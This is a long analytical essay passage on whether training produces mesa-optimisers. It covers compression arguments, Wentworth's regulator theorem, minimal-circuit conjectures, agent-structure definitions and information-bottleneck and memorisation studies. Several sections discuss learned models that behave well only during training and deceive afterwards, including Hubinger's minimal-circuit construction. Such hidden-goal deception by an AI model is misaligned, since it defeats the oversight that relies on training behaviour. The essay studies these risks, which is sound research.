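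In the toy model, this case has N = 1, x = 10,000 and f(x) = 2,000. The search is worthwhile even though N is as small as possible, because f(x) is less than Nx. It was not worthwhile in the earlier example because each run-time bit took 100 bits of training, while here it takes a fifth of a bit. The compression argument amounts to the claim that f(x) is small compared with the optimisation the search provides.

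The search program is short partly because it receives the maze as input. Without that input, the system would need to store the path or a map. The saving also depends on the task having structure that a general procedure can exploit. Hubinger and his co-authors point out that a system trained to classify random noise would be unlikely to benefit from compression, because no rule generates the right answers. Chess, by contrast, has an enormous number of positions, but one general strategy, a search guided by rules of thumb, works across all of them.

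The size of f(x) in a real neural network is much harder to estimate than the length of a computer program. A procedure that takes a few lines of code may need a complicated and unusual arrangement of weights, which training would have to find. On AXRP in 2021, Hubinger said he didn't know how hard it would be to write an optimisation procedure in a network's weights, but guessed that it would not be very hard, especially in a deep network, where earlier layers can generate possibilities and later ones refine them. He cited theoretical work connecting the functions that untrained networks tend to compute with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but said he had no strong results showing that search is simple in the sense that matters for training.

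### Why training might prefer short descriptions

Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons to expect a bias towards simplicity:

- Designers may build one in. They can penalise large weights, make different parts of a network share the same weights, or connect each part to only a few others.
- A network's architecture may make simple functions more likely to emerge from training even without any such penalty.
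- A network of limited size can represent only functions up to a certain complexity, so training has to get as much performance as possible out of the available capacity.

These reasons involve different kinds of simplicity. A penalty on large weights depends on their size, not on the length of a program that would do the same job. Sharing weights across an image saves parameters when the same pattern can appear anywhere in it, but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of parameters needed to represent a search. A limit on the number of parameters matters only if the network is small for its task. A network with a million parameters would have plenty of room to store the 10,000 turns of the maze.

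Network size also has two opposite effects in the paper's argument. Training a smaller network creates more pressure to find a compact policy, but a larger network can represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to be able to find an optimiser among them. The pressure to compress is therefore greatest in networks that may be too small to implement much search.

On the podcast, Hubinger also argued that longer training can strengthen the bias. He cited double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as training continues, sometimes after the network already fits all its training data. In his explanation, if training stops as soon as the network fits the data, the result may just be the first solution found. Further training selects among the many solutions that fit, and tends to reach a simpler one. If search is simple, more training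 should make mesa-optimisers more likely. He added that developers generally don't train networks far past the point of fitting the data, and that when training stops very early, built-in biases also strongly influence the result, but they are different biases.

The toy model doesn't give this result. Once training has used enough bits to produce the most powerful search that the system can run, any further bits go into tuning. With P = 100,000 and N = 1,000, a full optimiser still takes 10,000 bits and supplies 100 bits per situation, and tuning with the other 90,000 adds 90 bits per situation. Longer training favours search only if it strengthens a preference for simplicity, which the toy model doesn't include.

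Training on data about people may add to the pressure toward a learned optimiser. People often choose by comparing options, so a system that predicts their choices may need a search procedure. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest that the system could then reuse this procedure to optimise. For example, a program that predicts which flight a customer will book might rank the flights by price and convenience, as the customer would. Reusing the ranking procedure for another purpose would take a shorter description than adding a new one. But the program can predict a booking without doing anything to bring it about, so predicting optimisers is only a step towards the kind of mesa-optimiser that concerns alignment researchers.

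Compression could also affect what a mesa-optimiser pursues, because its objective takes up part of its description. Many different objectives lead to good behaviour in training, and Hubinger and his co-authors expect that some of the unintended ones will usually be simpler than any that match the designers' objective in all conditions. They compare this with human evolution. To care only about spreading their genes, people would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which early humans could not infer from their senses. An aversion to pain has a much shorter description because pain is directly available as input. It also saves computation, since a child doesn't have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children 20 years later.

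### The funnel from genome to brain

Evolution selects DNA, which guides the brain's growth, rather than choosing the brain's connections one by one. The 2019 paper calls this indirect route an information funnel and argues that it puts pressure on evolution to compress the brain's structure, which might favour mesa-optimisers.

Suppose a brain has 1,000 cells, and any cell may or may not send a connection to any other. A complete wiring list takes about a million bits. A genome with room for 10,000 bits can't contain the list, but it can contain rules for growing connections and for changing them in response to experience. The rest of the information can come through the senses during the animal's life. This limit prevents evolution from specifying every connection separately, whereas a preference for simple solutions would only discourage it.

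Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that deep learning has no such bottleneck, because training selects the individual weights directly. They thought one might appear if a system had to learn a single method for designing networks to solve many different problems. Researchers have since trained networks with artificial versions of the genome's bottleneck.

Training supplies only a limited number of bits, even without a funnel. The funnel limits how much information evolution can store, while P in the toy model limits how much selection takes place.

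An information bottleneck alone doesn't guarantee an optimiser. Plants also develop from DNA, and Hubinger and his co-authors describe them as following rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. A short description can consist of growth rules that produce a fixed set of responses. The bottleneck favours an optimiser only where the organism needs more varied behaviour than fixed responses can provide, and can learn during its life what the description leaves out.

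### Training as the first stage of a regulator

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth compares this pressure with the one that leads his regulator to store a model. Training corresponds to the regulator's first stage. It uses the training data but passes on only a set of weights. The trained system then receives an input that was not available during training. If designers knew that input in advance, training could simply store the right output. In Wentworth's account, the learned system may need models and optimisation because it has to process this later information itself.

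A commenter on the essay applied the theorem to an image classifier in a similar way. The training images are the early data, the weights are the memory, and new images are the late data. The late images have to be new because otherwise the weights could hold a list of answers. A system that solves mazes with locked doors fits the same scheme.

| In the theorem | In a trained network | In the maze example |
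|---|---|---|
| Early data, X | Training data | Training mazes |
| Memory, M | Weights | Weights |
| Late data | Input at run time | Layout of a new maze |
| Output, R | The network's output | Path to the exit |
| System's state, S | What the network has to predict | Which colour of door is locked |

One half of the proof carries over easily. Suppose the red doors are locked in one set of training mazes and the blue doors in another, and the network can see the colours of the doors but not the locks. In a new maze with doors of both colours, the network can use only its weights and the layout to choose a path, so if it finds the best path after either kind of training, its weights must differ between the two. This reasoning requires that the network performs well and that the best path through the new maze depends on which colour is locked, but it doesn't require limited storage.

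The other half is less secure. Under the theorem, two sets of early data that support the same beliefs about S must lead to the same memory, but networks usually end up with different weights after such training, because the weights also depend on their random starting values and the order of the examples. The weights may contain the relevant information about locked doors and much that is irrelevant. So the theorem's claim that the memory is equivalent to the posterior doesn't carry over unless something makes training discard the irrelevant information.

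The proof also assumes that the late data are independent of both X and S. In the maze example, this holds if the layout gives no clue about which colour is locked, but it often fails for ordinary inputs. A new photograph of a street, for instance, provides some of the same information about streets that the training photographs were meant to provide.

The theorem also puts no limit on the length of the policy, as in the coin game with its table of bets. It measures memory by the entropy of M, which depends on how much M varies with the early data. Suppose it is known before training that the red doors are always locked. The posterior is then the same after any training set, so the minimal memory is zero bits. A fixed program that searches for an unlocked path achieves this minimum. So does a fixed table that lists a 100-turn path for each of a million mazes, although the table takes about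 100 million bits to write down. The compression argument strongly favours the search program, but the theorem does not favour either.

Most importantly, the theorem yields a posterior, but not a search or an objective. The regulator's outputs must be the best available, but the proof doesn't require the regulator to compare possible outputs or represent the utilities.

The two cases also differ in what the system stores and what arrives later. Wentworth's regulator stores information about the state of the world, and the later data select the game it has to play. In the earlier example, the doctor's note describes the patient, and the question comes on Friday. A mesa-optimiser's weights contain a search procedure and an objective, and the later data describe the situation in which to pursue that objective. Inner alignment concerns the possibility that the stored objective is wrong. Wentworth's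 theorem doesn't address that possibility because its regulator need not store an objective.

The two arguments also differ on the role of run-time memory. Wentworth's conclusion depends on the system storing as little information as possible. But a maze search has to record which junctions it has visited, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that being able to save and reuse intermediate results makes mesa-optimisation more likely. A small working memory could therefore push a system to keep only relevant information but also make it harder to search.

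To turn the parallel into a proof, one would have to limit the length of the rule that computes an output from the memory and the late data, and then show that the shortest rule that performs well enough is a search. Hubinger and his co-authors make a plausible case that search can be a compact way to produce good behaviour, but they don't prove that it is the most compact way or that ordinary training would find it.

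## Why a compact policy need not be an optimiser

The shortest program for a task can be too slow to be useful. One very short way to sort a list is to shuffle it at random, check whether it is in order, and start again if it isn't. For ten items this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A slightly longer program that inserts each item into its proper place makes at most 45 comparisons. A preference for short descriptions alone would favour the shuffling program, but almost any limit on running time would reverse that.

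Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that search, meaning evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, uses too much computation for compression alone to favour it in neural networks. Vendrov thinks people expect search partly because human programmers so often write it. Programmers' time costs more than computer time, so they look for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly. Training a network instead has to find the parameters that give the best approximate answer within a fixed budget, which Vendrov imagines as at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Whatever part of that budget the network uses on candidates it then rejects is not available for a better direct policy.

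His argument applies only to search. He accepts that training may produce controllers that represent a desired outcome and act to bring the actual outcome closer to it, as a thermostat does.

Hubinger and colleagues also expected a time penalty to discourage mesa-optimisers, since it would favour rules of thumb worked out during training. But they noted that if a mesa-optimiser arose anyway, the same penalty could make its objective less likely to match the designers', because pursuing a ready-made proxy takes less computation at run time.

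### Whether the smallest circuit can search

Based on this reasoning, the 2019 paper speculatively conjectures that neither the smallest nor the shallowest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. A boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

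A circuit has no loops, so a step that a program repeats a thousand times needs a thousand copies. A circuit's size therefore reflects how much computation it does as well as how long its description is. For a yes-or-no question about a 20-bit input, a circuit can store all 1,048,576 answers and select the right one with about 3.1 million gates. A circuit that tests a million candidates, with 100 gates for each test, needs about 100 million gates, so it can't be the smallest. But if the input has 200 bits, the table needs more than 10⁶⁰ gates, while the search still needs only 100 million. A circuit smaller than the search may still exist, but the comparison with a table no longer shows that it does.

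Paul Christiano's *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) asked the narrower question of whether the smallest circuit for a problem can be a daemon, meaning a predictor with its own goals that predicts well only as long as doing so serves them. Christiano suspected that it never is. If a circuit reasons that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict. He also offered a second intuition, that a daemon must compute the answer somewhere, and the part that does so is a smaller circuit for the same problem.

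Christiano did not claim to have a proof. The parts of a computation may be so tangled, as in a cryptographically scrambled program, that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. That possibility blocks the most obvious kind of proof, but it doesn't refute the claim, because a smaller circuit can exist even if nobody has an efficient way to find it. Even if Christiano's argument succeeds, it would rule out only ulterior goals in the smallest circuit, not internal search, whereas the 2019 conjecture excludes both. For example, if a daemon plans delivery routes, deleting its deliberation about whether to cooperate would leave a circuit that still compares routes.

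Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues against the hope that a preference for speed would prevent deception. On this view, a system that behaves well only during training is slower than an honest one because it has to check whether training is over. In Hubinger's counterexample, each task supplies some labelled images and asks for the label of a new one. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit to reach an average score of B on these tasks works by training a classifier on the labelled images and then running it, and that on one task the classifier it finds is deceptive.

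Hubinger merges the tasks into a single task, which starts in one of the originals at random and stays there. With N original tasks, a policy π scores

V(π) = (1/N) Σ V_i(π)

on the merged task, where V_i(π) is its score on task i. This is the same average as before, so the same circuit is the smallest one that reaches B. A single task therefore exists whose smallest circuit is deceptive from some starting points. The smallest circuit contains the fastest way to find a classifier, but this need not be a way to find the fastest classifier, so whatever safety comes from speed doesn't pass from the circuit to the models it finds.

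A critic asked why the smallest circuit would learn at all when it could contain a ready-made classifier for each task. Hubinger answered that it probably would contain such classifiers at first, but that each new task adds another one, while a single learning procedure serves every task. If each classifier takes a million gates and the learning procedure takes 500 million, learning gives the smaller circuit once there are more than 500 tasks.

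Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception and never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It would transfer any other feature of the circuit's behaviour to the merged task just as well. The result therefore depends on the assumed example, which already contradicts the 2019 conjecture because a circuit that searches for a good model is an optimiser. Hubinger has shown that if minimal circuits can learn, and can learn something deceptive, then being minimal does not protect against deception. Whether they can learn remains open. Christiano thought the question mattered mainly for the concepts that an answer would require, because almost all realistic training also has a strong bias towards simplicity.

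### Half a search procedure

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, each of which must improve its performance or at least not damage it much. A search procedure could be short, fast and accurate and still never emerge, if every network similar to it performs badly. Hubinger and his co-authors use the term "reachability" for how difficult it is for training to arrive at an algorithm in this way. They suspect that a large part of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. A chess network that lists possible moves gains nothing from the list until it can also predict where the moves lead and judge the results.

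Some tasks offer a more gradual route to planning. A chess network could first learn to notice that a move loses the queen at once, then that it loses the queen two moves later, and each addition would win some games. *Social agency* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar progression as a common assumption about intelligent agents, in which reflexes generalise to rules of thumb and then to a planning algorithm, but expresses doubt that humans develop this way.

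Training can produce search more easily in a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly. Suppose a search takes 20 rounds and each round needs ten weights. If every layer has its own weights, the search needs 200 weights, and training has to discover the same operation 20 times. A recurrent network needs only ten, and any improvement to one round improves them all. It can also save intermediate results and return to them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this relaxes the time limit, because the computation can continue after the network produces its first output.

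Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have no such loop within a single pass. But a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers runs the same weights again for every new word, and it can read what it has already written. So an argument about what fits into one pass doesn't apply to what the model can do over a long answer.

### Nim and the arbitrary maze

Search also has competitors that are short themselves. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, as the 2019 paper notes, and the game of Nim has a single rule that covers positions of any size. Two players take turns to remove counters from heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the best move with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, write the sizes in binary:

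| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right move leaves an even number of ones in every column. Here only the twos column has an odd number of ones, so the player takes two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. The opponent's next move changes a single heap and so makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make every column even again. An empty table is even in every column, so this player eventually takes the last counter.

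In Python, the rule takes about 80 characters, and a program that tries every continuation takes about 100. With ten heaps of 15, the rule needs one pass to total the columns and another to choose a heap. A search might have to examine up to 3.3 million positions, even if it ignored the order of the heaps and never repeated a position. The rule is shorter and faster, so a penalty on either length or time favours it.

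Training might still fail to find the rule. If each binary digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a network that ignores just one heap will get a column's parity right only half the time. An almost complete version of the rule can therefore be no better than guessing. Training can have difficulty finding some direct rules, just as it can with search.

An arbitrary maze has no such rule. A grid of 20 by 20 cells has 760 places where a wall could stand between neighbouring cells, which gives 2⁷⁶⁰ possible mazes. No table could hold a route for each, and a single wall can change which route is open. But a short program can start at the entrance, number the cells one step away, then the cells one step from those, and so on until it reaches the exit. Vendrov makes an exception for randomised mazes, which have few regularities for a shortcut to exploit.

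Vendrov's limit of 50 sequential steps rules out the numbering, which advances one move per step, because a winding route can be 399 moves long. A procedure that repeatedly doubles the distance it covers stays within the limit. It first records which cells are one move apart. Two cells are within two moves of each other if some cell lies within one move of both, and within four if some cell lies within two moves of both. Nine doublings cover 512 moves. Each doubling checks 400³ = 64 million combinations, and the record takes up 20 kilobytes, so a network with his budget could determine whether a route exists between any two cells.

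Many problems fall between Nim and the maze. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves systems of linear equations directly, without comparing candidate solutions. Amortised inference does the heavy computation during training, using many examples to fit a network that maps each input straight to an answer. One network in the game-playing program AlphaZero learns to imitate the results of the program's tree search. Vendrov expected that this network doesn't search when it runs alone, but he thought it might fail in unfamiliar situations in much the same way as the search it imitates.

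### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

If a Nim player who uses the column rule makes the same winning moves as one who searches, their play doesn't show which method each uses. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked the more general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short encyclopaedia-style entry, calls a positive answer a "pre-formal conjecture". Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it.

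A giant lookup table is an apparent counterexample, because it could list the best action for every possible sequence of observations and so match any agent's behaviour without planning. Garrabrant did not accept this as a direct refutation, because something agent-like may have had to search for the entries. He was willing to count an agent-like architecture in a program's history as well as in the program itself. In the discussion under Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), a commenter raised the case of a virus that steers a whole population towards coughing without planning to. Evolution could be the agent in that case. But counting a program's history does not help detect mesa-optimisers, because every trained network was produced by an optimiser, the training process.

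Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) focuses on the policy's internal structure. Its working hypothesis is that an agent has a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of its values, which is used to choose among those outcomes. Altair excludes lookup tables by limiting description length. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, so with one-bit observations, 30 steps require about 2.1 billion rows.

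The formulation runs every policy in every environment of some class and keeps those that, after t steps, fall short of ideal performance by at most δ and take no more than n bits to describe. Let struct(π) be a policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hoped-for theorem states that every remaining policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where ε shrinks towards zero as the policies run for longer and the permitted shortfall gets smaller. The limit n has to be large enough to admit at least one real agent, since otherwise no policy might perform well enough to remain. Altair does not yet call the statement a conjecture, because struct and most of the other terms have no definition.

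A limit on length rules out the table but not the column rule. If the environments were all games of Nim, the rule would play perfectly however long the test ran, and it is shorter than the search program, so the theorem would be false for that class of environments. Altair gives a similar example of mazes without loops, where keeping to the left-hand wall always leads to the exit. In a maze with loops, the same rule can lead round a free-standing block of wall for ever. For the theorem to be true, the environments must therefore be varied enough that every short rule of this kind fails, and nobody has specified how varied that is. Altair also suggests testing policies in a larger class of environments, where a table would run out of rows but an agent might still cope.

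### The case for general-purpose search

Variety of this kind is central to the definition of general-purpose search in Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), which is a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Wentworth thinks critics of the compression argument picture search too crudely, as producing complete plans and throwing away the bad ones. People rarely plan like that. Someone with a busy week who needs groceries looks at the calendar first, because free time restricts the options most, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be.

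Such a search has to be efficient without a separate set of rules of thumb for every goal. One general method is to ignore some of the constraints and use the solution of the easier problem as a guide. For example, if a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line, so a program can first explore the corridors that reduce its straight-line distance to the exit. This guide suits one kind of environment, but it works for many starting points and destinations. Wentworth thinks this is typical, because the constraints in an environment stay much the same whatever the goal.

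A search program can also call itself on subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle, provided that it accepts any start and destination. Wentworth concludes that a compact system would benefit from a single planner that takes the goal as an input. In Nim, if the organisers banned an arbitrary list of moves, the search program would only have to skip them, whereas the column rule might recommend a banned move. Thane Ruthenis added in the discussion that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they could not have memorised a response. Where failure is fatal, this creates a direct pressure towards generality, even without a preference for short descriptions.

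Vendrov changed his mind considerably. He accepted that general ways of producing rules of thumb are a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses them. But he thought the point about search calling itself applied only to recurrent networks, and still rejected the compression argument.

Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition seems to include inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which doesn't involve weighing proposals. The doubling procedure for the maze is also ambiguous, because it accepts any start and any exit, as Wentworth requires, but never evaluates a complete route. *Searching for Search* (2022) says of researchers in general that "we don't even know what 'search' is". For inner alignment, it may be more useful to ask whether a system contains an objective that could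 be replaced without changing the planning machinery. A network that plays Nim perfectly by the column rule has no such objective.

### Simplicity and counting

The remaining dispute is over which policy training produces when several perform equally well. Counting the possibilities gives different results depending on what one counts. Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no answer for each of 1,024 inputs and is trained on half of them. Then 2⁵¹² rules fit the training data, and nearly all of them are right about half the time on the other inputs. If training were equally likely to produce any of these rules, networks would almost never generalise to new inputs, but they often do. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). The objection applies equally to an argument that mesa-optimisers are likely just because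 there are many of them.

Wentworth counts settings of the weights instead. When a policy needs fewer weights, the rest are free to vary, so a larger share of the possible settings produce that policy and training is more likely to find it. If each weight can take 1,024 values, each free weight multiplies the number of settings that produce the policy by 1,024. This explains why networks generalise, since regular rules tend to need fewer weights than lists of exceptions.

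But the count favours search only if search needs few weights in the network being trained. The 20-round search above needs 200 weights when each layer has its own. A direct rule that needs 150 would then correspond to 1,024⁵⁰ times as many settings, so the count would favour the rule. A recurrent network can reuse the same ten weights in every round of the search, and there the count would favour search by an even larger factor. The same algorithm can therefore need few weights in one architecture and many in another, and we can't tell which from its length as a computer program.

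Vendrov doubts that training selects for short descriptions at all. He attributes generalisation to a preference for weights with a low L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which many training methods penalise. A network can have a short description and a high norm, or the reverse. A million weights all equal to 3 can be described very briefly, but their squares add up to nine million. The squares of a million random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 add up to only about 3,300, but listing the weights to ten bits each takes ten million bits. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the measures may be closer in practice. He reported then-unpublished mathematics in which the volume around a solution depends on how many independent features the network computes and how large they are. He thought this was a kind of complexity measure, though perhaps not exactly description length.

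Vendrov also argued that if most weights were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but that in 2022 they seemed to manage a factor of about two before performance collapsed. Bushnaq answered that it would already be a large effect if half the directions were free. A free direction may also involve changing many weights together, in which case developers can't remove it by deleting individual weights.

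## Whether neural networks are trained under such limits

Wentworth's theorem assumes a penalty on storage, and the compression argument assumes a penalty on long descriptions. Developers rarely penalise either directly when they train a neural network. A network may still be limited in how much information passes between its layers, how much it retains from earlier inputs, or how much its weights can hold. The evidence for each of these limits differs a good deal.

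### What passes between layers

In a simple network, each layer receives only the outputs, or activations, of the layer before it, so later layers cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that training makes the layers discard most information irrelevant to the task. They trained small networks to give yes-or-no answers to 4,096 input patterns, with layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to two. For each layer T, they tracked I(T;Y), its information about the right answer, and I(X;T), its information about the input. I(T;Y) rose during a fitting phase of a few hundred passes through the data. I(X;T) then fell during a much longer compression phase, and the layers ended up close to the best trade-off between the two that the information bottleneck method allows.

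Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression largely explains why deep networks do well on new data. They attributed it to stochastic gradient descent, which bases each update on a small random sample of the training data. Once errors are small, the updates are mostly noise, and they argued that this noise erases details of the input that don't affect the answer. If they were right, ordinary training would produce something like the minimal memory in Wentworth's theorem without an explicit penalty on storage. They added that the result needed checking on larger problems. When they trained their own networks on only 5% of the data, compression also removed information about the answer.

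The main difficulty is measuring I(X;T). These networks contain no internal noise, so the same input always gives the same activations. If no two of the 4,096 patterns give exactly the same activations, the layer identifies the pattern, and I(X;T) is 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this holds for almost any weights. Even a narrow layer can preserve all the information about the input, since a real number can carry information in its later decimal places. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is infinite.

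Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained a changing figure by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and treating all activations in the same interval as equal. Their neurons used the tanh function, which flattens out near 1 for large positive inputs and near −1 for large negative ones. Suppose a neuron outputs tanh(wx), where w is its weight and x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3:

| Weight w | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = 3 | Intervals used |
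|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.99999 | 0.99999997 | 1 |

As the weight grows, the measured information falls from 1.58 bits to zero, although the three outputs still differ. Weights also grew during training in the 2017 experiments. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with small enough intervals, the estimates stayed near 12 bits.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the compression phase with tanh, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU layers showed no compression phase, yet the network still did well on new data. They found the same contrast on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a different way of estimating information. They also trained tanh networks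 on the entire dataset at every step, which removes the randomness that supposedly causes compression, and those networks compressed about as much. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns overfitted even as they compressed, so compression did not guarantee good results.

One of their experiments partly supports the bottleneck view. A linear network received 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose and then fell while it was still learning from the useful ones, and its total information about the input kept rising. The noise would have corrupted the output, so suppressing it reduced the network's error. Discarding a harmless detail, such as the order of two coin tosses, would not reduce error, but a regulator with minimal memory would discard that too.

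Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each neuron's output, which made very similar activations hard to tell apart and mutual information finite and meaningful. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, a digit-recognition network made about 50 validation errors, the same as without noise. With less noise, the 2017 tanh network did compress, because inputs with the same answer moved into tight clusters. But when they added a penalty that prevented the clusters from forming, the compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. They also constructed a small network that compressed with a variant of ReLU, so the activation function alone does not determine whether a network compresses. In a more typical image network, they divided each activation into just two intervals and could still distinguish nearly all of 10,000 images at every layer.

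The argument has continued since. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts that a published response accused Saxe and his co-authors of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and that Shwartz-Ziv himself observed no compression phase in later work with Alemi on infinitely wide networks. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists a later analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a larger image network. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) compares compression with accuracy at the end of training. Less information about the input went with higher accuracy for some combinations of architecture and dataset and with lower accuracy for others, with some strong correlations in both directions. Compression evidently happens in some networks, but it looks unlikely to be a general law of training or the usual reason that networks generalise.

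### Language models as lossy compression

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression, much as an MP3 file drops frequencies that people can't hear. They examined versions of the open OLMo2 models saved during training, and estimated how much information the activations carried about the current token (the input) and the next one (the output), where a token is a word or part of one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output rose first, and information about the input began to fall at about the time the prediction error levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Across 47 models from several developers, those with more output information per bit of input information tended to score higher on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

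These estimates also depend on the chosen resolution. The method ignores the length of each activation vector and softly assigns its direction to a set of random reference directions, and Conklin and colleagues claim only that the results are useful for comparing models on the same data. A fall in the measured information also need not mean that the model is forgetting. Early in training, a model might represent "bank" in nearly the same way everywhere, and later represent it differently in a passage about a river and in a financial report. The token would then account for less of the variation in the activations, so the measured information about it could fall while the model kept more of the context. In fact, the better-performing models had proportionally less information about single tokens and more about short sequences. The two phases also appeared with sequences of up to four tokens,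 but longer sequences recur too rarely for this method, and the models processed up to 512 tokens at a time.

Other measures give different answers about which models compress, and in which layers. The one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model expanded its representations but then moved slowly away from the optimal trade-off. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), which measures how activations spread across directions, found that even models below one billion parameters expanded their representations and then consolidated them. In a trained model, activations are most compressed in the middle layers. Yet *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models separate meaning from shared wording cleanly only in later layers, after the activations have begun to expand again.

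A network can compress its activations without being short of capacity. A layer that represents each token by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits. If such a layer discards information, its width is unlikely to be the cause.

### What a network can look back at

The memory in Wentworth's theorem carries early data forward to a later decision. In a recurrent network, the hidden state does this. It is a fixed-length list of numbers that the network updates after every input. A state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds at most 16,000 bits, however many tokens the network has processed. A random sequence of 100,000 tokens from the same vocabulary contains about 1.66 million bits, so the network would lose at least 99% of it. Real text is more predictable, but a long enough text will still contain more information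 than a fixed-size state can hold.

This is the closest match to the theorem's premise in an ordinary architecture, although it only caps the total information stored and does not penalise each bit. After two coin tosses, the state has ample room for the full record, so the cap creates no pressure to merge heads-then-tails with tails-then-heads. Once the history outgrows the state, some information must be discarded, and the best summary that fits may be coarser than the posterior, as in the coin game with room for only two values.

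A transformer instead stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token in every layer. When it processes a new token, it computes a third vector, the query, compares it with the stored keys, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. This operation, called attention, lets the network use its whole context again at each step, and the memory grows with the text. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, each token adds about 4.2 million bits to the memory, roughly 250,000 times the number needed to identify the token.

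A transformer is more like a colleague with a recording of the whole examination than one with only the doctor's note, because it can look up whatever is relevant after the question arrives. In the coin game, it can keep every toss in order and count the heads only after it receives the size of the payment.

The merging half of the theorem's proof then fails for the transformer, as it does for any regulator that has no penalty on storage, because nothing makes the transformer save space. So if transformers form belief states anyway, as some experiments have found, the memory theorem doesn't explain why.

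Some limits remain. The context window is finite, and a system that has to summarise old text to make room, or leave notes for a later session, is in the same position as the doctor. Some designs save hardware by limiting attention to recent tokens or replacing part of it with recurrent layers, and they again have to rely on a fixed-size state for anything further back.

Transformers can also perform only a limited number of sequential steps per token. If a text describes 1,000 swaps among five cups and then asks where the ball is, a model with 32 layers can't work through the swaps one at a time between reading the question and producing its next token. It may do better to prepare partial results while it reads, or to write out intermediate steps. This limit could push the model to keep a running summary of the ball's position, but Wentworth's theorem doesn't cover limits on sequential steps.

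### How much the parameters can hold

The case for a real limit is stronger for the weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information weights can store by training small transformers on random strings (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and the whole string 704. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one only by memorising it.

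The better a trained model predicts a string, the fewer bits someone who has the model needs to write it down. If the model gives every correct token in a 64-token string a probability of one half, the string takes 64 bits instead of the 704 it would take without the model, so the model has memorised 640 bits of it. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

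For GPT-style models, the maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter. By this measure, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Increasing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

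The exact constant depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure with Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to its own transformers, using random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

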